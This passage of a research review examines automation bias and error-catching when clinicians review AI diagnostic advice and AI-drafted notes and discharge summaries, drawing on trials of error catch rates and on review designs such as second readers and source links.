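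Kim and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using a commercial product and having every radiologist read every case with and without it. Nine radiologists read 20 scans of brain arteries, with at least four weeks between the two readings. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm (a bulge that can rupture).

The three radiologists with less than a year in neuroradiology changed their judgements the most. They rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly not" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

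The inexperienced readers also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. Their readiness to believe the marks probably contributed to both results. Training them to distrust the software could make them miss some of the extra aneurysms it helped them find. All three groups read faster with the software, by about 43 seconds a case on average.

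The scans were chosen for their false alarms and correct marks, so they show little about errors of omission. The readers' comments do suggest a risk, because many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might have missed. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, but he considers the evidence for this kind of harm preliminary.

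In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation with 20 radiology residents. Half were early in their training, and half were in their last two years and had completed a breast-imaging rotation. The residents read 15 invented cases as text, each with a supposed AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

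| Correct management recommendation | Fitting estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents' stability seems to conflict with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that radiologists with 15 years' experience were still swayed. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The residents had a report that already described the findings, so anyone who knew the BI-RADS rules could apply them without interpreting an image. The misleading estimates also differed from the fitting ones by a median of 41 percentage points, and an error that large should be easier to recognise than a suggestion one category too high.

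Experience reduced automation bias in all three imaging studies, but only Kim and colleagues compared readers' aided work with their unaided work. The very experienced group in that study had three members, so a hospital that relied on seniority alone to prevent this bias would be taking a risk.

### Whether explanations help

A clinician who can see why the software reached its answer might notice that the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, using models they had deliberately biased. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

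A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. On these figures, the gain from the standard model would be cancelled out if a little over a quarter of the predictions were biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations in the biased cases showed the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Besides making the diagnosis, clinicians had to work out what the highlighted area meant and why it should not count. They may instead have taken the highlighting as a sign that the model had found something.

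Newer work also gives little evidence that highlighting the areas behind an AI prediction helps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant. The same review covers an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. They reported better understanding, more satisfaction and more trust. More trust helps only if the model is right, and Liu and colleagues report that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

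*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports higher accuracy, but the researchers tested only correct advice. In such a study, an explanation that makes clinicians more willing to follow advice will raise accuracy even if it does not help them judge whether the advice is right.

These findings weaken the case for explanations as a safeguard, though mostly for explanations that highlight regions of an image. They bear only indirectly on FDA's test of independent review, which concerns software that doesn't analyse images. When a line in a drafted letter links to its source in the chart, the doctor already knows how to check that source. Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor the study of neurosurgeons addressed whether such links reduce automation bias.

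### Doctors' notes in the PreA trial

The strongest-looking evidence against automation bias with language models comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with a medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or did not use it.

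Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Doctors working this quickly might be expected to adopt whatever the chatbot proposed.

To look for signs of this, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 576 clinical notes on patients who had used PreA from 300 on patients who had not. It performed close to chance, with an F-score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in any of five parts, including diagnosis, tests and treatment. Tao and colleagues call the result "compelling evidence" that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content.

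This result is fair evidence against wholesale copying, but the study's design made copying difficult. The researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. The classifier would also have had trouble detecting a doctor who adopted a diagnosis and wrote it in her own words, especially if she might have made it anyway.

The specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases, counting those where the doctor's diagnosis was among the possibilities the chatbot had listed. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the doctors and PreA disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. Where they neither agreed nor disagreed, the doctor had left that part of the note blank. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it therefore matched PreA's more than nine times out of ten. They may have deferred to PreA, or they may have reached the same correct answer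 themselves. They did pay attention to its suggestions, since 63 of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions named its preliminary diagnoses as a feature they valued.

Automation bias causes harm when the advice is wrong, but the researchers did not deliberately add errors to the advice from the chatbot, PreA. A more direct test would compare specialists' diagnoses of patients whom PreA had misdiagnosed with those of similar patients who had not used it. If PreA was seldom wrong, even 2,069 patients might be too few for this test.

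### What planted errors can show about practice

An evaluator can plant errors in AI advice and compare doctors who saw an error with doctors who didn't. These comparisons are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but they don't reliably show how often this happens in hospitals. The differences between the two groups are also not all in the same direction.

Doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, about four times as long as the specialists using PreA spent with a patient. Hurried doctors would probably catch fewer errors. But the specialists could ask the patient another question, and a ward doctor can order a test or call a colleague. The trial doctors were reading vignettes and could do none of these things. Neither Qazi and colleagues nor Dratsch and colleagues varied the workload, so the idea that workload causes automation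 bias is still mostly inferred from other fields.

The mix of cases in a study can also change how clinicians behave. A doctor who sees three wrong recommendations in six cases has good reason to become suspicious of every recommendation, which could make her look more careful than she would be at work. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists may also unconsciously shift their threshold for flagging an abnormality when an unusually high share of the cases they read are cancers.

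Most randomised evidence also comes from static text, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In the paper's simulation, physicians received spoken AI advice while still questioning the patient, and the researchers again found signs of overreliance.

Wrong automated advice has caused harm in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

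Results from breast screening are more reassuring. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. It should have been higher with AI if radiologists had stopped looking wherever the software flagged nothing. Individual radiologists may still have deferred to the software when it was wrong, but in this programme the benefits outweighed any resulting losses.

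Months of using AI may also affect a reviewer's own skill, which an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot measure. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez discusses, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could account for the drop, but if AI caused it, doctors who use such software become less able to notice what it misses.

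### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice. The radiology societies' statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls this algorithmic aversion and lists it as the opposite of automation bias.

The usual example is an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

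The physicians would have scored higher if they had copied the model's good answers. They may never have seen those answers, rather than rejected them, because a doctor who asks a chatbot one narrow question may not get its full diagnosis. In the chest-pain study, physicians were shown GPT-4's advice directly for two of the four questions, and many changed their minds. How a system delivers its advice may matter as much as how far doctors trust it.

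Bad experiences with older detection software are another possible cause. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography pilot, said many colleagues had had them and might distrust AI as a result. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues add that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

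Warning doctors about AI errors could therefore reduce one problem and worsen the other. The aim is for doctors' trust to match the quality of the advice. Some designs try to signal that quality case by case, and one of them raised scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, advanced residents adjusted their trust without such help. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI estimate was 5 when it fitted the case and 1 when it was misleading. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3, so they noticed some difference between good and bad estimates, but they still followed many of the bad ones.

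## Which errors clinicians catch in AI-drafted records

Trials of AI diagnostic advice are a poor guide to how well doctors check AI drafts, because a doctor who is given a diagnosis knows which claim to judge. When she checks a drafted discharge letter, she may have to find the errors among fifty claims and also notice what the letter wrongly leaves out. Studies that compare a draft with the version the doctor was willing to send provide better evidence.

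### Additions, altered meanings and omissions

AI-drafted notes can describe events that never happened. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes and found that two of them described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash. A doctor who reads such a note soon after her call has a fair chance of noticing the error, because she knows she didn't examine the patient.

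Altered meanings are harder to notice because most of the sentence is true. In another consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two products recorded it as given. A draft can also change how certain a statement is, such as by turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares scribe drafts with clinicians' replacement text. Clinicians added hedging words more often than they removed them, which suggests that the drafts tended to express more certainty than the clinicians had. The comparison covers only passages that somebody changed, so it can't show how many overconfident sentences clinicians left unchanged.

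Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page points to them. To find the missing chest X-ray in the pneumonia letter, the ward doctor would have had to remember it or check every chart entry against the draft. *CARE* (2026), a paper on software that flags likely omissions in medical summaries, includes a small test of how well clinicians find them unaided. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with flags and some without. Without flags, they found about 50% of the real omissions (95% interval 41% to 60%), but individual rates varied widely, at 70%, 63% and 20%. Ward doctors might do worse because they are busy and haven't been asked to mark omissions, or better because they know the patient.

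### The paediatric emergency trial

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted as a preprint in October 2026. The researchers counted what doctors corrected in AI drafts for real patients. They randomised 153 children who were going home. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor edited and signed. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-assisted ones.

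The main question was whether families would understand the discharge better, and they did not. The difference in how well their understanding matched the record was −0.01 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.10). The error counts are more useful here.

| Error in the AI draft | Present | Corrected by the doctor | Left in the final record | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
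| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

Review reduced errors from about 75 per 100 drafts to about 33 per 100 final records. But the doctors were three times as likely to remove an addition as to correct an abbreviation.

With only 22 errors of each type, both rates are imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These intervals assume that the errors are independent, and they would be wider if one doctor or one recurring abbreviation accounted for several misses. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

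Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot a claim with no support in the chart but skim past a plausible expansion of an abbreviation. The trial did not test this explanation, but it fits how the two errors look on the page. An invented symptom is a whole claim that the doctor doesn't remember, while a wrong expansion is a real medical term that appears where the correct one should be. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either one reads naturally in a list of past illnesses. To catch the error, the doctor has to go back to the abbreviation and work out what its writer meant.

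The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). They corrected 24 errors in total, so in at least 24 of the edited drafts every change was for some other reason, such as wording or a missing detail. The edit rate was almost identical to the catch rate for additions, but it was three times the catch rate for abbreviations. A manager who saw only the edit rate would probably conclude that doctors were checking carefully, even though they missed most of the abbreviation errors.

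The overall catch rate of 55% also hides the difference, though less completely. This is because it depends on how many errors of each type the model makes. Suppose doctors keep the same two catch rates, but the drafts contain 40 wrong expansions and ten additions. The overall rate falls to 38%. With 40 additions and ten wrong expansions, it rises to 71%, although the doctors are no more careful. A hospital that compares two wards, or two versions of a model, therefore needs the rate for each type. Omissions would need their own row, but Yesil gives no count for them.

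### What zero serious discrepancies allows

The final records contained at least 20 errors, but the trial's raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 records. This is good news for these patients, but weaker evidence that the next thousand patients' records would also be free of such discrepancies.

If 5% of AI-assisted records contained a serious discrepancy, the chance of a clean sample of 58 records like this one would be 0.95^58, or about one in 20. By convention, statisticians treat 5% as the highest rate consistent with the data, and dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of that limit. In a department that discharges 10,000 children a year, a 5% rate would mean 500 records with a serious discrepancy.

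The true rate may be far lower than the upper limit, and zero is still the best single estimate. The researchers would have needed about 300 records without a serious discrepancy to lower that limit to 1%. The 59 conventional records also had no serious discrepancies, so the trial can't show which method is safer in this respect. Children going home from an emergency department also tend to have short records and few drugs, so the same rate of abbreviation errors could do more harm in the letter of a 71-year-old on a blood thinner.

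### Replies that physicians edited and still got wrong

An earlier simulation also showed a gap between editing a draft and correcting its errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were ready to send.

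epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports how 20 physicians handled AI-drafted messages containing factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient. Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the physicians, so 25% to 35% caught it. The physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged and edited the other 55% to 65%, about twice the share they corrected. Many must therefore have edited a draft without correcting the error. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

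These physicians were answering invented patients, which may have made them less careful, and they had no personal knowledge of the patients to check the drafts against. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a high proportion that may have made the physicians more alert to errors, as in the trials of diagnostic advice.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often correct names, doses and test details in AI scribe drafts. They also turn long paragraphs into lists, move surgical history to the right heading and delete repeated text. Software that measures editing by the number of changed characters would give a moved paragraph hundreds of times the weight of a corrected dose, since correcting "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" changes only two characters.

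### Lighter editing and more invented details at NYU Langone

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, Small, Austrian and O'Donnell compared hospital courses drafted by AI with ones written by physicians at NYU Langone Health in New York. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The researchers used general medicine admissions from December 2023 lasting four to eight days. For each admission, a physician wrote one version and a language model built into the hospital's record software wrote the other.

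Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes reading a patient's chart. They then had three minutes to edit each pair of versions to meet a written standard: complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content (confabulation). Without knowing who or what had written each version, they changed 32% of the characters in the AI versions and 45% in the physicians'. Eight attending physicians, also unaware of the origin, then rated the edited versions.

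The total scores were similar, with a mean difference of 1.70 points on a 40-point scale (P = 0.46). The attending physicians rated the AI versions as more complete but found more confabulations (invented details) in them, which remained after the residents had edited the text. The researchers did not plant errors, so the results do not show what share of errors the residents caught. The AI versions were edited less but contained more confabulations, so a hospital that monitored its drafts by edit rate alone would have ranked them above the physicians' versions.

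William Small, the lead author, attributes the risk partly to automation bias. He told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct. That is plausible on a ward, but the residents in this study didn't know which text a machine had written, so the cause can't simply be that they trusted the machine more. Fluent prose may be enough to make readers less careful, whoever wrote it. The three-minute limit probably contributed too, as did the fact that the residents had not treated these patients. NYU Langone has since linked each fact in the drafts to its source note.

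### What the Stanford physicians reported

In a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care, 11 attending physicians received nightly drafts from MedAgentBrief, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system wrote 1,274 hospital course summaries for 384 discharges. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians used the AI text in 57% of their final discharge documents. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

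The physicians judged that 88 of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University (2026) adds that 21 had mild potential for harm, but that makes 110 ratings for 100 summaries, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The summary rated moderate correctly recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that he had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated infection. A family doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treating. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and decided that it posed no risk.

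Physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the 25% is best read as a minimum. For the same reason, the researchers' statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" had to be true of the ones reported. Some of these were mild, such as missing plans for stable chronic conditions, or details that the draft mentioned with too little emphasis. Others matter more, such as a summary that left out competing diagnoses and so made the case look settled.

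Another reason for caution about the physicians' impressions is that nearly a third of them thought the system saved more than 15 minutes a summary, while the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant. People who misjudge their own time by that much may also misjudge how thoroughly they read.

The share of discharges in which doctors use AI text depends on how researchers measure it. In a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) found that staff had copied text from the model's draft in 58.5% of admissions, but only 29.1% of the final letters contained recognisable AI text. Some staff had presumably rewritten what they copied. This makes errors harder to track, because a doctor can rephrase a sentence completely and keep the wrong fact in it.

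### How often scribes make errors before review

The number of errors that reach the record depends on both how many the model makes and what share doctors catch. If one hospital's AI scribe makes an error in 10% of notes and doctors catch a fifth of them, 8% of signed notes are wrong. If another hospital's scribe makes an error in 40% of notes and doctors catch four-fifths, the result is also 8%, but the two hospitals would need quite different remedies.

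The Ontario government tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. Its procurement agency sent vendors two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that all 20 approved products had produced inaccurate notes. Nine had put invented information in the notes, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen had missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

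These percentages are shares of products, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best result. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, with no minimum, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. Ontario left doctors to correct errors, under guidelines to review each note, but did not require them to confirm in the software that they had done so.

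Fox and colleagues tested far more notes per product. They ran 142 consultations through their three scribes: 57 recorded British consultations with actors as patients, 45 American encounters and 40 scenarios written for the study. This produced 565 notes, which no clinician edited. In twelve searches, a language model flagged 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance left 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The figure falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right.

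Language models did nearly all the counting, so Fox and colleagues had people check samples. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings without knowing which items the models had accepted, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The physician also reviewed nine important findings that the models had rejected and judged all nine to be real errors. This suggests the count is more likely too low than too high.

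The measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with the same model and evidence but a more lenient instruction for confirming errors. The share of possible errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had at least one error, depending on the standard. The figure of "one note in three" therefore reflects a strict standard, and a buyer can compare two AI scribes only if the same people or software judged both in the same way.

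Different standards and units of counting probably explain much of the spread in other figures. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of their own notes. According to Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of the notes had no significant error. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted sentences instead of notes. Some of the researchers work for Tortus, and the research was not independent of the company's product.

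| Study | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with at least one confirmed error | 31.3% |
| UC Davis pilot | Notes with an omission the physician noticed | 18% |
| UC Davis pilot | Notes with a hallucination the physician noticed | 11.5% |
| UC Davis pilot | Notes with a significant error | 5.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Products that recorded the wrong drug | 60% |

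The rate per sentence is much lower than the others, but it implies a much higher rate per note. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes with 30 sentences will have at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 1.47%.

Auditors also disagree about which errors are most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in four earlier studies that Fox and colleagues cite, but 23.1% of their own findings. In one of the four, Taylor Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes on simulated encounters. According to The Hospitalist, they found an average of 3.0 errors per case with potential for moderate to severe harm. Fox and colleagues' 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes. The UC Davis physicians found omissions in 18% of notes, close to the 15.4% that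 Fox and colleagues found.

An unpublished scribe-vendor comparison described by Fox and colleagues comes closest to linking error rates with catch rates. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's notes, while unassisted clinicians found them in 6.2%. Either the software raised many false alarms or the clinicians missed most of the errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the two percentages alone.

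### Errors in notes that clinicians write

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write their own notes, and the usual alternative to a checked AI draft is a letter that one tired doctor writes and nobody checks. Comparisons of the two have so far had mixed results.

People tend to write better notes of single visits than AI does. RT's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that in the Veterans Health Administration test, the AI scribes scored lower than 18 human note-takers in all ten areas of quality. Another vendor's study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, given that they were describing their own visits. Fox and colleagues suspect that the study used a very strict standard, which would have inflated the AI rate too.

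Models appear to do better at summarizing hospital stays. At Stony Brook University in New York, physicians compared AI summaries with human-written ones for 60 stays of 7 to 21 days. They preferred the AI version in 95% of cases and found fewer omissions in it, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*. Both kinds contained errors, and there was no significant difference in how harmful the errors were, though 60 stays are too few to rule out a difference. A long stay may produce more entries than a doctor has time to reread, but a model can process them all.

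The AI versions in the NYU Langone study were also more complete, but they contained more invented content. A doctor who switches from writing letters to checking them may therefore face fewer omissions but more additions. Doctors in the paediatric trial caught most additions, so this could be an improvement, provided the drafts do not also introduce many wrong expansions and other errors that read well.

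Editing can also make a draft worse. In a South Korean study that JUCM summarises, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, some manually and some by editing AI drafts. Raters scored the edited notes above the manual ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 on a five-point scale), correctness, conciseness and usefulness. The unedited AI drafts scored higher still for completeness, at 4.34, evidently because the physicians had cut things that the raters wanted to keep.

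## Review designs that aim to catch more errors

Hospitals can end up with fewer faulty records if the model makes fewer errors, if reviewers catch more of them, or if reviewers less often damage drafts that were correct. The number of faulty outputs after review is

outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) + correct outputs that reviewers spoil

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 discharge letters, and 100 of them contain one error each. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 40 faulty letters remain. If they also introduce a mistake into 1% of the 900 correct letters, for example by writing "stopped" for a drug the team had only paused, they add nine more. The hospital then sends 49 faulty letters instead of 100.

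Either halving the model's error rate or raising the catch rate to 80% would leave 20 uncaught errors, so a hospital can compare the price of a better model with the price of better review. As models improve, the correct letters that reviewers spoil matter more. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the same reviewers remove six errors and spoil about ten correct letters. By count alone, review then does more harm than good, though it may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are the dangerous ones.

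### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a pharmacist reads every letter after the ward doctor, and he also misses 40% of the errors. If his misses are independent of hers, he overlooks 40% of the 40 errors she left, and 16 of the original 100 remain. All 40 remain if he overlooks exactly the errors she did.

The truth usually lies between these figures, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the paediatric emergency trial, doctors missed 18% of unsupported additions and 73% of wrongly expanded abbreviations, or 45% of errors overall. If a second doctor missed each type at the same rate, 3% of the additions and 53% of the abbreviations would remain, or 28% of all errors. Almost all of these would be abbreviations. Multiplying the overall 45% by itself gives a lower estimate, about 20%, because it treats all errors as equally hard to catch.

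A second reviewer is more useful to a hospital if their blind spots differ from the first reviewer's. A pharmacist may notice an error in a drug's status that two ward doctors would both miss. Hiding the first reviewer's marks also helps, because a second reviewer who sees a corrected letter may assume that no errors remain.

Software can be the second reviewer too. The breast-screening trial ScreenTrustCAD used AI as an independent reader whose results the radiologists did not see. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this worked better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio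 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

### Judging before the AI output appears

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. She is then less likely to adopt the AI's answer without noticing, and the record shows what she thought unaided.

The evidence that this order improves decisions is weak so far. Koshy, Olson and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with an AI system. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. In both groups the system then wrote a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports the average scores:

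| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians who judged first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who judged the case first did not differ significantly overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better. This is expected when the AI is usually right, because leaning towards its answer then raises the score. Judging first is meant to protect patients for whom the AI is wrong, and an average over mostly good advice is weak evidence of whether it does. Judging first may also lead doctors to defend their own answer against good advice.

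*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this design used by radiologists in the German screening programme. The software shows an alert only after the radiologist has called a mammogram unsuspicious, and only if it rates that mammogram highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had breast cancer.

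Those 204 cancers are about an eighth of all the cancers found in the group. Some would have been found anyway, because two radiologists read each mammogram and the other one may have suspected cancer. The design adds little reading time overall because the alert appears in fewer than 1% of examinations, although those took a median of 99 seconds to read, against 30 seconds for examinations the software had not classified. The study was observational, radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

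Judging first takes much more time when the model drafts text. A doctor who writes her own discharge letter before opening the model's loses the time the model was meant to save. As a compromise, she could list the drug changes, pending tests and follow-up appointments before the draft appears. That takes a minute or two, and it might have reminded the doctor in the pneumonia case about the chest X-ray. A hospital would have to test whether this would work on a busy ward.

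### AI comments on the clinician's own entries

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician writes the record and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual roles. The software, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinician fills in the diagnosis and treatment. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The clinician can accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

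In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI decision support software. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and family physicians then rated the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the software had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

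Patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the software, but its interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which means no effect. The researchers sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

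University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the better ratings as improved decisions in its headline, but the raters judged what officers had written. Officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so some records may have improved more than the care did. Agweyu and colleagues cite an earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), as evidence that better documentation went with fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. That study covered 39,849 visits with an almost identical tool.

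The trial's most useful result for designers is that the software was much better at detecting errors than at getting officers to correct them. Physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Since so few of the alerts were bad, most of these must be cases in which an officer did not fully follow sound advice. Officers may sometimes have had reasons that were not recorded, such as a patient who could not afford the drug.

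The model cost about four US cents per patient to run, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the software uses, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### Links from each statement to its source

NYU Langone added source links after its study of AI-drafted hospital courses. A doctor who doubts "apixaban: continue" can open the chart entry with a click instead of searching for it. Because checking takes less effort, she will probably do it more often.

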